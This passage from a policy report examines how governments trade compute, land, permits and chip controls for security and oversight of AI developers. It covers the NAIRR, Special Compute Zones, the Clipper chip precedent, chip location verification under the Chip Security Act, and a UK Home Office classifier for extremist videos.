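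Other developers may be further ahead with these chips. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) describes Ascend chips as widely used for large-scale training as well as inference. DeepSeek's failure in 2025 is therefore a poor guide to what the chips can do now.

The more immediate problem is getting enough chips. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek are waiting more than a year for the latest chips, an analyst told The Straits Times. Wenzhou's largest voucher would cover about 1% of the price of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend chips and costs about $8 million.

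Vouchers cannot quickly relieve the chip shortage, because they help developers pay for chips without increasing the number that factories can make. If every city paid a bonus for using domestic chips, cloud companies could raise their rental prices and keep much of the money. To attract investors, South Korea relaxed a similar preference for Korean processors in its national computing centre.

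## Research compute and proposals to trade inputs for security in the United States

The leading American AI developers own or rent far more compute than the federal government could lend them. The government's main compute programmes therefore serve scientists, and private companies supply much of their capacity. Some policy researchers have suggested that the government offer developers land, electricity and faster permits, rather than compute, in return for better security.

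### The National AI Research Resource

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and teachers access to computers, data, AI models and training. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024. It had supported more than 800 research projects by September 2026, with contributions from more than 25 private partners, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

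Most users work at universities or other non-profit institutions. The pilot has accepted startups and small businesses only if they already have a federal grant, so an ordinary AI company does not qualify.

In advice to the White House, the Institute for Progress (IFP, 2025), a think tank in Washington, proposed that the NAIRR host open-source models from American startups and small companies for free or at a discount. A narrow model, such as one that reads a single type of medical scan, may have few users, but keeping a GPU always ready to run it costs about $49,000 a year at $5.60 an hour. On a public system, many such models could share the same GPUs.

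NSF's published totals count projects and people, not GPU-hours. The pilot's initial funding gives a rough idea of the scale. If all $110 million of public and private contributions had paid for compute, each project would have received:

$110 million ÷ 800 ≈ $137,500, or about 24,600 GPU-hours

That is similar to a medium-sized Fast Lane grant in the EU. The real average could be higher, because partners may have contributed more since 2024, or lower, because the money also covers data and support.

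The NAIRR still has no permanent legal status, though a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to give it one. NSF is setting up an operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre will run the NAIRR's portal, connect the providers and train users (Executive Gov's *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*).

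NSF is also spending $100 million on up to ten regional AI hubs. The money will pay for coordination, training and teaching materials, while universities, states, philanthropists and companies pool resources to build and run the computers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in NSF's announcement that the partners would reach a scale that no federal program "could achieve alone".

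### Companies' pledges to the Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The Department of Energy, which has 17 national laboratories, is building a platform that connects its supercomputers and scientific data. By July 2026, more than 15 federal agencies were taking part, with over $5 billion in federal funding, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

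On 8 October the administration announced $2.4 billion in private pledges, in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century* (2026). The Vanguard USA listed the eleven companies:

| Company | Pledge |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1 billion |
| AMD | $500 million |
| OpenAI | $200 million |
| Anthropic, Google | $150 million each |
| AMP, Emerald AI | $100 million each |
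| Amazon Web Services, Armada, Crusoe, Micron | $50 million each |

The companies promised compute credits and scientific software, not cash. If the whole amount were compute credits priced at $5.60 per GPU-hour, it would buy about 429 million GPU-hours, enough to run 49,000 GPUs for a year. The White House did not specify how long the companies have to deliver, how the agencies will divide the credits or how the companies calculated their value.

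A compute credit can cost the company that provides it much less than its face value. If a cloud company charges $5.60 for a GPU-hour that costs it $2 to provide, a $150 million pledge at full price would cost it about $54 million. But if it had to turn away paying customers to meet the pledge, it would lose the full $150 million in sales. The Straits Times' *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge as he honours tech executives* noted that it was unclear how companies would set capacity aside for scientists while demand was so high.

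Amazon Web Services will provide up to $50 million over three years to federal science agencies and their research partners, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. Applicants must submit proposals, and winners receive credits towards their existing contracts. At $5.60 per GPU-hour, the full $50 million would keep about 340 GPUs running for the three years.

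Companies also take part in the research. The Department of Energy required large teams applying for a $293 million round of Genesis funding to have a private partner. The first 278 winning teams included more companies than any other type of organisation (FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). A company that donates credits may therefore gain experience with scientific problems and a chance to turn researchers into customers.

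Some federal compute goes to private companies. In November 2026 the Department of Energy opened the Idaho National Laboratory's computing facility to nuclear energy researchers, including those in industry. Its machines include Arco, a supercomputer with Nvidia H200 GPUs, and the programme that funds it provides free access, according to The Vanguard USA's *INL Computing Facility Is First DOE-NE HPC User Facility* (2026). A reactor company could apply to the same department for both uranium and computing time.

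### Private money for a public laboratory

Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, wants private investors to finance most of a new supercomputing centre on its land. The plan grew out of a partnership announced in October 2025, under which Nvidia and Oracle would build Solstice, a machine with 100,000 GPUs. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said he had offered companies the department's land and scientists and asked how to make a deal that was "a win for you and a win for us" (FedScoop's *Nvidia, Oracle to build Energy Department’s largest AI supercomputer* (2025)).

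In July 2026 Argonne asked companies, universities and other organisations how they could help build, finance and use its planned AI supercomputing centre. It estimated that the first phase would need at least $6 billion of private investment within 18 months, according to Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026). The completed centre would provide computing on the scale of 100,000 GPUs. Smith (2026) reported in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* that Nvidia has agreed to supply GPUs as an anchor partner.

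Investors will want to know how much of the capacity they can sell. Suppose, optimistically, that $6 billion pays for all 100,000 GPUs and that they last five years:

$6 billion ÷ (100,000 × 8,760 hours × 5) ≈ $1.37 per GPU-hour

If scientists received half the hours free, paying customers would have to cover $2.74 per hour, plus electricity, staff and interest for the whole centre. This could still be profitable at today's prices, but the investors would bear the loss if prices fell. They would probably ask for a smaller public share or the right to reduce it. South Korea had to give up majority control of its national computing centre to attract a bidder.

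In its reply to Argonne, the Coalition for Academic Scientific Computation (CASC, 2026), which represents 112 research computing organisations, urged the laboratory to protect an affordable tier for academics and students. It also recommended letting smaller universities reserve capacity together through regional centres and making accounts easy to set up. Many of CASC's members run such centres and would benefit from some of these changes, but the concern is reasonable, since a university that needs a separate legal agreement for a few thousand GPU-hours may not bother to apply.

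### What the government has to offer

The Department of Energy controls few chips compared with the largest AI developers. Its supercomputers use about 230 megawatts of power in total (Myshatyn, *Genesis Mission*, 2026). OpenAI plans to lease a single data centre campus at a former government uranium enrichment site in Ohio that could eventually reach 8 gigawatts, about 35 times as much (AFP, *OpenAI to lease massive new AI data center in US*, 2026).

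An offer of 1,000 public GPUs would therefore give officials little influence over OpenAI, although the same offer is enough to make Korean companies accept a public ranking of their models. If scientists come to depend on compute credits donated by AI companies, the companies could threaten to withdraw them, and officials may hesitate to impose terms that the companies dislike.

The government has other things that developers want, such as federal land, scientific data and the power to issue permits. In a request for information about a planned consortium to build AI models, the Department of Energy (2025) asked for ideas on what to require in return, such as having companies release new models first in the United States and share them with allies.

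### The bargain in Special Compute Zones

IFP has the most developed proposal for such an exchange. It wants the government to create "Special Compute Zones", where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts if they agreed to strong security.

IFP's *Special Compute Zones* argues that competition can discourage AI developers from investing enough in security. A company that spends heavily to protect its models from Chinese state hackers has less money and time for building better models, and may fall behind rivals that spend less. Each company might therefore choose weaker security for itself even if it would prefer that everyone had strong security. The paper treats this as a market failure that the government should correct by tying help with energy and permits to security requirements.

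Officials would first choose the zones. Suitable places include federal land, retired coal plants that already have grid connections, and areas with nuclear power or good conditions for solar or geothermal energy. Concentrating construction in a few regions would reduce the number of authorities involved and let several projects share the cost of power lines.

The government would then speed up construction in three main ways:

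- **Permits.** Agencies would use emergency and national security provisions in environmental law, and exempt some low-impact work from detailed review.
- **Equipment.** The Defense Production Act lets the government require manufacturers to fill certain orders first. Officials would use it to move zone projects up the queue for gas turbines, transformers and other scarce equipment.
- **Finance.** Federal loans would help pay for new power plants and for converting old energy sites.

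Arnab Datta of IFP argued that the main obstacle to new power is slow permitting rather than a shortage of energy. In *Compute in America*, Datta cited the Cardinal-Hickory transmission line, which took a decade to approve.

In return, the companies would have to meet security requirements. IFP suggested adapting existing standards, including the strictest cybersecurity level for defence contractors and the rules for cloud services that hold sensitive government data. It acknowledged that these standards would not stop the most capable attackers, so under its proposal the government would also screen staff, test defences and advise on site design.

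For the long term, IFP wanted the Department of Defense to build a pilot data centre that could withstand routine attacks by the most capable states, a standard that researchers at the think tank RAND call Security Level 4. No AI training centre had reached that level when IFP made the proposal in 2025, so officials would have had to set requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet at full scale.

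The AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises large technology companies, would set different conditions for the use of public land. Its *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* called for data centres to meet renewable energy requirements and take part in state reviews of how they affect other customers' bills. A government could impose both sets of conditions, but each new condition would make the zones less attractive to developers.

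### Whether companies would accept

A company would compare the cost of better security with the value of opening sooner. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 GPUs, customers will pay $5.60 per GPU-hour, and the security requirements cost $1 billion. If the zone lets the company open six months earlier, it gains:

100,000 GPUs × 4,380 hours × $5.60 ≈ $2.5 billion in sales

Even after paying for electricity and staff, the company might well accept. If the zone saved only one month, the extra sales would be about $409 million, and the company would refuse. The government's leverage therefore depends on how slow and difficult construction is elsewhere.

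Developers have built a lot without zones. More than $500 billion had gone into new AI data centres by mid-2026, according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026). For the Ohio campus, OpenAI arranged a 20-year lease with SB Energy, which will build and operate the site, and Nvidia guaranteed some of the lease and power payments (Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*). But the first capacity there will not open until 2028, so even a company with rich partners might accept security requirements in exchange for faster access to power.

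The government has also weakened its position by offering some of the benefits without requiring security in return. President Biden signed an order in January 2025 that would have leased federal sites to AI developers who met conditions that included security measures. President Trump replaced it that July with an order to speed up federal permits for data centres generally. A company that can already get a fast permit has less reason to accept inspections in exchange for one.

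Priority for equipment may be a stronger incentive, because it is harder to get elsewhere, but it also does more harm to other people. If a manufacturer can make ten large turbines a year and zone projects take eight, a utility that ordered three for a city may have to wait for one of them. Under IFP's proposal, the public gets better-protected AI models in return for that delay, but the city's residents might reasonably prefer to have the turbine sooner.

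### Who would inspect the sites

IFP's filing names security standards and proposes an "AI Infrastructure Czar" to coordinate the work, but it does not assign inspections to a particular agency. Under the standards it borrows, government assessors check defence contractors at the strictest level, while private assessors do much of the checking for federal cloud services.

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied this problem for RAND. They examined seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government and the AI industry. They found that these systems worked less well when any of four elements was weak:

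- an organisation with enough authority, money and expertise;
- clear security requirements;
- checks on whether companies comply;
- penalties, or the ability to withdraw benefits.

The Atomic Energy Commission's supervision of the uranium plant at Apollo was weak in several of these at once.

Mitch and colleagues then compared four ways to improve security at AI developers:

| Approach | Security | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
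|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for developers that sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation with the government | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements about systems that do not yet exist. Special Compute Zones most resemble the second approach, because companies choose whether to join and receive a benefit if they meet the requirements. RAND's researchers warned that companies will stay out of such a system if it is too strict. That is a serious problem for IFP, which aims to protect against the world's best hackers. A developer with weak security and good access to electricity would be the least likely to join.

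For mandatory standards, the RAND team suggested audits, in-person inspections, government attempts to break into the systems, and protection for employees who report problems. The zones could use the same methods, because a company would agree to them in its contract. Private auditors would be easier to find but might be lenient with the clients who pay them. In the autumn of 2026 the Trump administration and leading AI companies signed an accord that relies on outside auditors for safety assessments, so officials would probably prefer private auditors for the zones too.

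### After a breach

Many of the benefits the government provides are hard to take back once a site is running. A developer no longer needs a construction permit after the site is built, and nobody is likely to remove a turbine that powers a data centre.

Officials could keep some leverage by handing out the benefits in stages. Suppose a company plans a 5-gigawatt campus in five equal phases, and inspectors find after the second phase that it has stopped screening staff who can copy its models. The government could refuse to speed up the third phase until the company fixes the problem. This threat would lose force after the fifth phase, so the contract would also need fines or a deposit that the company forfeits for violations. A federal lease or loan could outlast construction and give the government another way to enforce the rules.

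RAND's penalties for its mandatory system range from correction plans and graduated fines to suspending operations. The smaller penalties may be more useful in practice, because officials would be reluctant to shut down a site if hospitals, banks and government agencies all relied on models running there, and the company would know that.

The contract should also distinguish between breaking the rules and suffering an attack. A company might meet every requirement and still lose a model to a foreign intelligence service. If it faced the same fine as a company that ignored the requirements, it would have a reason to conceal the theft. And if government experts had designed some of the defences, the company could blame them for the failure. The contract would need to state which party was responsible for each part of the system, an issue that also arose in the dispute over headsets and noise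 in Britain's Ajax vehicles.

### Gradual state control

Some people object that bargains like this would slowly put AI companies under state control. Researchers at the think tank Convergence Analysis used the term "soft nationalization" in 2024 for a process in which the US government gains influence over AI developers through many separate measures without taking ownership.

Each measure can look modest on its own. A company might accept a federal site, then a loan, then government screening of its employees and regular inspections. Officials might then ask it to release new models in the United States first. After several years, it would still have private shareholders, but it might be unable to expand, hire senior engineers or launch a product without official approval. A president who disliked the company could delay its next permit and cite security as the reason.

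Supporters can reply that joining a zone would be voluntary, and that companies that joined would keep their models, profits and control over their products. Governments routinely attach conditions to public help. US defence contractors, for example, accept inspections of the government equipment they hold and remain private companies.

The reply is convincing only if companies have a realistic alternative to accepting the terms. If zone projects take most of the available turbines, a developer that refuses may wait years for power, which leaves it little real choice. The conditions also need limits. Rules about locks, staff screening and access to model files clearly serve the bargain's security purpose, but a rule about which customers a company may serve needs a separate justification. Publishing the terms and letting companies appeal to an independent body would make it harder for officials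 to add political demands later.

The government can restrict an AI company even if the company refuses public help. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The government had not supplied Anthropic with compute. But export controls only restrict who can receive a model. The government would still need the company's cooperation, or a new law, to make its models harder to steal by paying for guards, vetting engineers or redesigning a data centre.

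## The Clipper chip and proposals for AI chips with built-in controls

A government can build its conditions into a chip instead of writing them into a contract. The US government tried this in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let investigators with legal authority decrypt them. Congress is now close to requiring a different control for advanced AI chips, which would show where they are.

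Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. By the early 1990s ordinary businesses could afford it, and the FBI worried that its wiretaps would stop working. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, designed the Clipper chip at the Justice Department's request.

The government supplied the Clipper chip's design and its cipher, the mathematical method of scrambling data, but not the chips themselves. Under the White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993), the attorney general would ask manufacturers to install the chip, which they would buy from Mykotronx, the California company that programmed it. A programmed chip initially cost $26, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*.

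### How key escrow worked

The Clipper chip used an escrow arrangement, in which third parties held keys and would hand them over only when someone met an agreed condition.

Each chip had a serial number and its own permanent key, which officials split into two halves. The White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) named the two holders as the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a division of the Treasury.

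Neither half of a Clipper key revealed anything about the key without the other. As a simplified example, suppose a key is the last digit of the sum of two random digits. If one agency holds 4 and the other holds 9, the sum is 13 and the key is 3. A thief who steals only the 4 still cannot rule out any of the ten possible keys. Clipper's actual halves were each 80 binary digits (bits) long.

When two people made a secure call, their devices agreed on a temporary key for that call. The chip encrypted the conversation with it, then also transmitted a locked copy of the temporary key and the chip's serial number. To listen in, investigators would:

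1. get legal authority for a wiretap, normally a court order, and intercept the encrypted call;
2. read the serial number using a "family key" common to the chips;
3. send the serial number and proof of their authority to the two agencies;
4. combine the two halves to obtain the chip's permanent key;
5. use that key to unlock the temporary key, and the temporary key to decrypt the call.

The agencies would know only serial numbers and key halves, not who owned each device. But the permanent key could decrypt every call the device made, past or future, including calls the court order did not cover. Officials planned to have investigators' copies of the key destroyed when the investigators' authority expired. An industry group thought the chip itself should prevent such misuse, and NIST replied that future designs could add technical limits.

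### A cipher that users had to trust

The NSA kept Clipper's cipher, Skipjack, secret. If it had published the cipher, anyone could have built equally strong devices without leaving keys with the government. The secrecy also kept buyers from checking for hidden weaknesses.

To reassure them, the government let five outside experts study the cipher, Skipjack. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) described their assessment as overwhelmingly positive. The experts found no significant risk that anyone could break Skipjack by a shortcut. They also estimated that it would be 36 years before trying every Skipjack key cost as little as trying every key did then for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's existing cipher.

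DES had 56-bit keys and Skipjack had 80-bit keys, so Skipjack had far more possible keys:

2^80 ÷ 2^56 = 2^24 ≈ 16.8 million times as many

Each extra bit doubles the work. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, 24 extra bits give 24 × 1.5 = 36 years of protection.

This was good evidence that the cipher was strong, but it could not show that officials would guard the keys properly. Most buyers still had to rely on five people's judgement. The NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, after the programme had failed.

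### The government as first customer

Clipper was voluntary, so the government tried to make it popular by buying it. John Podesta, a White House official, explained the reasoning in July 1993 in a reply to 114 questions from companies and privacy groups. He said that private buyers had often adopted secure products that the government had paid to develop, and that most people might choose Clipper too if large federal orders made it cheap and easy to find.

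AT&T had already developed a small device that encrypted calls with DES and worked with any wired telephone. Sessions (1993), in *Clipper Encryption*, a briefing that the FBI's director sent to the White House, set out a plan to put Clipper in it instead. AT&T would make 9,000 devices for the government by April 1993:

9,000 devices × $1,000 = $9 million

When the White House announced Clipper in April 1993, it promised to buy only "several thousand" devices. Each cost $1,000, about half as much as the secure telephones that agencies were using. The money would probably come from a Justice Department fund of forfeited assets.

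It is unclear how many devices were sold, but there was almost no private market for them. According to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, the government was the only major customer, and most of its devices sat unopened in storage for over ten years. Price was also an obstacle. Shostack (1994), in *Response to NAS Crypto Questions*, reported that one device cost $1,300, and a secure call needed one at each end.

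Low sales also made the key system extremely expensive for each user. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) estimated that it would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. If the 9,000 planned devices had been the only ones in use, the annual cost would have been:

$16 million ÷ 9,000 ≈ $1,800 per device

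That is more than the device itself cost. With a million devices, it would have been $16 each.

### Objections and replies

NIST asked for comments in July 1993 before making Clipper an official standard for federal purchases. It received 320, of which only two were favourable, according to Kehl and colleagues. The main objections were:

| Objection | Industry groups | Individuals | Government's reply |
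|---|---|---|---|
| Officials had not explained how they would store and release keys | 19 | 213 | The attorney general would settle this separately from the technical standard |
| It might be a first step towards banning other encryption | 5 | 200 | Use was voluntary, and the administration would not propose new limits |
| It might infringe individual rights | 10 | 199 | Investigators would still need legal authority |
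| The cipher was secret | 15 | 193 | Secrecy prevented people from using it without escrow |
| It would hurt US companies abroad | 8 | 28 | Companies could still make other encryption products |
| Criminals would not use it | 1 | 20 | Widespread use would make strong encryption easily available |

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, collected and forwarded 225 of the 298 comments from industry and individuals, so the counts partly reflect one group's campaign. But a CNN/Time poll in March 1994 found that 80% of Americans opposed Clipper.

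The reply about criminals was weak. Podesta acknowledged that people trying to avoid wiretaps could buy a different product, or encrypt a call by other means before Clipper encrypted it. The government was counting on most criminals to use whatever was convenient.

Foreign customers had even less reason to buy. CPSR (1993), a group of computer professionals concerned with the social effects of technology, thought these customers were unlikely to want security products whose keys the US government held. In February 1994 the White House made Clipper products easier to export to most countries, but the US government still held the keys.

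Companies could also expect to bear the loss themselves if a flaw in Skipjack, Clipper's cipher, exposed their secrets. Podesta said that the government did not issue warranties for its ciphers or compensate users if one failed. According to Shostack, AT&T's documentation disclaimed responsibility if the government or anyone else tapped the phone.

### Why the policy failed

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a weakness in the mechanism that gave investigators access to calls. Kehl and colleagues called this the final blow to Clipper. Jarvis and Martin argued in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that it did not decide the fate of key escrow. They interviewed 11 people involved in the dispute, and none named Blaze's discovery as the decisive factor. They also noted that the government was still pursuing key escrow in 1997.

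These accounts are easier to reconcile if we treat the chip and the wider policy separately. Clipper was defunct by 1996, but by then the administration had proposed a new version in which trusted private companies would hold the keys. From October 1996, companies could get permission to export products with 56-bit keys, up from 40, if they committed to building key recovery into future products. The export licences lasted six months, and companies that made no progress could lose them.

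More than 50 companies joined an alliance to develop the technology, but their commitment was doubtful, since one of the alliance's best-known members, Jim Bidzos of the encryption company RSA, publicly attacked the government's plan in 1997.

Jarvis and Martin concluded that the policy ended mainly because the companies feared losing foreign customers. The European Commission rejected key escrow in October 1997, which ended hopes of an international system. Most of the interviewees supported Jarvis and Martin's explanation, but they were recalling events from more than 20 years earlier and may have wanted to defend their own roles. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, put more weight on court rulings and public concern about privacy.

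It is also uncertain whether the companies' fears were justified. Stewart Baker, then the NSA's chief lawyer, said that "nobody looked too closely" at their argument. He suggested that the keys for products sold in Turkey, for example, could have stayed there under the control of Turkish courts. There is therefore stronger evidence that the argument persuaded politicians than that it was correct. In September 1999 the White House removed almost all restrictions on exports of retail encryption products.

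### What controls an AI chip could contain

Current proposals for AI chips range from reporting a location to blocking certain uses:

| Control | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Show that a chip is within a certain distance of a known place | Demonstrated on H100s |
| Networking limit | Let a chip exchange data quickly with only a limited number of others, making it less useful for training very large models | Proposed |
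| Remote enforcement | Let an authority slow down or disable a chip if its owner breaks the rules | Proposed |
| Multiparty control | Allow a risky training run only if several parties approve | Proposed |

The last three come from Sastry and colleagues, who warned that such ideas vary greatly in readiness and some need fundamental research. Multiparty control most resembles Clipper, because no organisation could act alone.

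Location checks are much closer to routine use. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* described a common method, which relies on modern GPUs' ability to prove their identity with a secret key. A server at a known location sends the chip a signal, the chip responds, and the server measures the delay.

Signals travel through fibre-optic cable at about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer in 5 milliseconds, the signal has had time to travel at most 1,000 km there and back:

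200 km × 5 ÷ 2 = 500 km

The chip is therefore no more than 500 km away, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur. A slow response proves much less, because the chip could be far away or the network could be busy. If the chip does not respond, it may be switched off. Officials would still have to investigate before accusing anyone of smuggling.

Shortly before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate on 3 December 2026, the company announced that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its location technology. The requirement will test the method on a larger scale, on terms Nvidia chooses.

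### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a version in the House. The aim is to catch AI chips that companies export legally to one country and smugglers then move to another, particularly China. Under the bill as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* described it in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have to:

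- require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips;
- make chipmakers report credible information about diverted chips;
- study further safeguards against misuse and theft.

The bill does not specify how chipmakers should verify locations. These provisions also do not require chips to shut themselves down or report what their owners are calculating.

By November the Senate had added the bill and two related measures to its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over exports of advanced chips. The Match Act would press US allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

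On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three in the final defence bill. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, according to unnamed people cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has not yet passed the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

President Trump's administration had helped lawmakers revise some of the measures but had not endorsed them by mid-November. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military funding (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). The measures could still change before the bill reaches him. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a different chip measure removed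 from that year's bill.

Congress is also considering ways to catch smugglers without new technology. In May 2026 the Senate passed a separate bill that would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines the government collects for illegal chip exports, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Tips could expose shell companies and false paperwork, which a location check cannot detect.

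### Requiring controls or supplying them

Under the Chip Security Act, the government would regulate chips rather than supply them. Chipmakers would have to provide the location check and would probably pass some of the cost on to customers. With Clipper, the government developed the technology itself but let companies refuse it.

A government could also put controls in chips that it lends to developers. Only the borrowers would have to accept the controls, and the US government has few chips to lend compared with what leading US developers already have.

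A location check would add little in a public computing centre, where staff already know where the chips are. It would be more useful for GPUs on a contractor's premises, where it could quickly correct outdated records like the US Air Force's.

Remote enforcement would give a lender more power over the borrower. Suppose a ministry lends a startup 1,000 GPUs that stop working unless the ministry renews a digital licence each month. If the startup breaks its agreement, the ministry can disable the chips by not renewing the licence, without sending anyone to collect them, though it cannot take back a model the startup has already trained.

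The same control could also fail and cut off the startup's compute. If the ministry's licensing system breaks down for a day, the startup loses 24,000 GPU-hours, worth about $134,000 at $5.60 an hour. The agreement should specify whether the ministry must replace those hours and who pays if the interruption ruins a training run.

### Which of Clipper's problems would return

Companies that disliked the Clipper chip could buy other encryption products. An industry survey in June 1993 counted 133 American products and 143 foreign ones. People could also download the encryption program Pretty Good Privacy for free, though it was hard to use.

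AI developers have much less choice than Clipper's intended buyers did, because most of the world's AI compute runs on Nvidia's chips, and alternative chips can't be downloaded the way encryption software can. If every Nvidia chip had to include a location check, most developers would probably accept it. The problem of attracting voluntary buyers, which ruined Clipper, would largely disappear.

Foreign distrust would remain. A company in the Gulf or South-East Asia might worry that Washington could later turn a location check into a way to disable its chips. It could try to buy Huawei's chips instead, although these are scarce for now. As Chinese production grows, an American mandate would be more likely to cost Nvidia sales. Sastry and colleagues listed such shifts to other suppliers among the risks of controlling compute.

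Some of Clipper's critics feared that a voluntary standard would lead to compulsory controls. Chip buyers have a similar reason for concern, because the Chip Security Act starts with location verification and orders a study of further safeguards. Congress could reduce this concern by requiring a new law before officials can add any control that restricts use.

The NSA kept the Clipper chip's cipher, Skipjack, secret to stop people from using it without escrow. A location check for AI chips can use published methods and keep only each chip's key secret. Independent researchers could then test the design, which would be far more convincing than a private review by five experts like the one Skipjack received.

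Location checks would intrude less on privacy than Clipper, since a chip's location in a data centre reveals much less than a telephone call. Controls that examine what a chip is calculating would be more intrusive and could expose a developer's commercial secrets. Sastry and colleagues recommended exempting small-scale computing from such controls and developing methods that protect privacy.

Tampering is a more serious problem for AI chips than it was for Clipper. NIST estimated that Clipper's physical protection would last one to four years against specialised laboratories spending $1 million to $4 million. A researcher told Transformer that smugglers sometimes move as many as 10,000 GPUs in one shipment. At $36,000 each, these would be worth $360 million, so a smuggler could afford to spend far more than $4 million on defeating the control.

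Developers can also avoid a location check without tampering with a chip, by renting one over the internet. A GPU in Malaysia can pass every test while a Chinese company uses it remotely. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate such rentals, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Officials would need the cloud company's customer records to enforce it, because the chip's location does not reveal who is using it.

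## Safety filters and tests made with government help

Governments sometimes know more than technology companies about a danger the companies want to prevent. Counter-terrorism officials study propaganda full time, and nuclear weapons scientists know what a bomb-maker would need to ask. Britain and the United States have put some of this knowledge into filters and tests that companies can use with their products.

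### A detector for Islamic State videos

In February 2018 Britain's Home Office announced a classifier that recognised Islamic State propaganda videos. The government had paid ASI Data Science, a London startup now called Faculty, £600,000 to build it. ASI trained it on more than 1,000 of the group's videos. In tests it detected 94% of such videos and wrongly flagged about 50 in every million others, according to the Home Office's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online*.

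The Home Office meant ASI's classifier mainly for small platforms. Islamic State supporters had used more than 400 platforms in 2017, and many of the smaller ones could not afford to develop their own tools. Platforms could already compare uploads with the digital fingerprints of known propaganda, but that method misses new videos. The classifier analysed the pictures and sound, including a transcript of what people said, so it could also recognise new videos.

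YouTube's engineers had told the Home Office that they would consider such a tool feasible only if it wrongly flagged no more than 0.005% of videos, or one in 20,000. To test the classifier against that target, ASI spent several weeks downloading the first few thousand videos uploaded to the internet every hour, and ran hundreds of thousands of them through it. The Home Office's chief scientific adviser approved the method (Faculty's *Lesson 01 Home Office*).

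This was a serious test, although errors this rare are hard to measure. If ASI used 200,000 videos, it would have expected only about ten wrong flags, so chance alone could make the measured rate about half or double the true one.

### Why most alarms can be false

The number of false alarms sounds tiny, but Islamic State videos are also rare. How useful the classifier is therefore depends on the base rate, the share of uploads that really are propaganda:

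| Islamic State videos per million uploads | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 9 | about 1 | 50 | 16% |
| 100 | 94 | 6 | 50 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 940 | 60 | 50 | 95% |

With ten such videos in a million, most flagged videos will be harmless. The classifier works as well as it does in the bottom row, but there are fewer such videos for it to find.

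When it announced the tool, the Home Office wrongly said that only 50 of a million randomly selected videos would need human review. That figure counts only false alarms, but moderators also have to watch the videos that the classifier flags correctly. The Home Office and ASI admitted the mistake to Channel 4 FactCheck for its article *The government is fighting ISIS online but could it censor journalists*. Faculty's *Stopping the spread of online Daesh propaganda* (2022) later repeated the mistake, stating that a platform with five million uploads a day would have only about 250 flagged videos to review.

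A larger share of the classifier's flags would be correct on small platforms that terrorists target heavily, because propaganda makes up more of the uploads. If a site received 10,000 videos a day and 100 were Islamic State propaganda, the classifier would catch 94 of them and raise a false alarm about once every two days.

ASI measured the false-alarm rate on a random sample of the internet, most of which looks nothing like propaganda. News reports from Syria and recordings of Islamic prayers are much easier to mistake for propaganda. ASI's John Gibson told Channel 4 FactCheck that the company had worked hard to train the classifier not to flag such videos more often than others, but that he did not know whether it still did so. Faculty later wrote that the classifier could tell such videos from propaganda, but gave no false-alarm rate for them.

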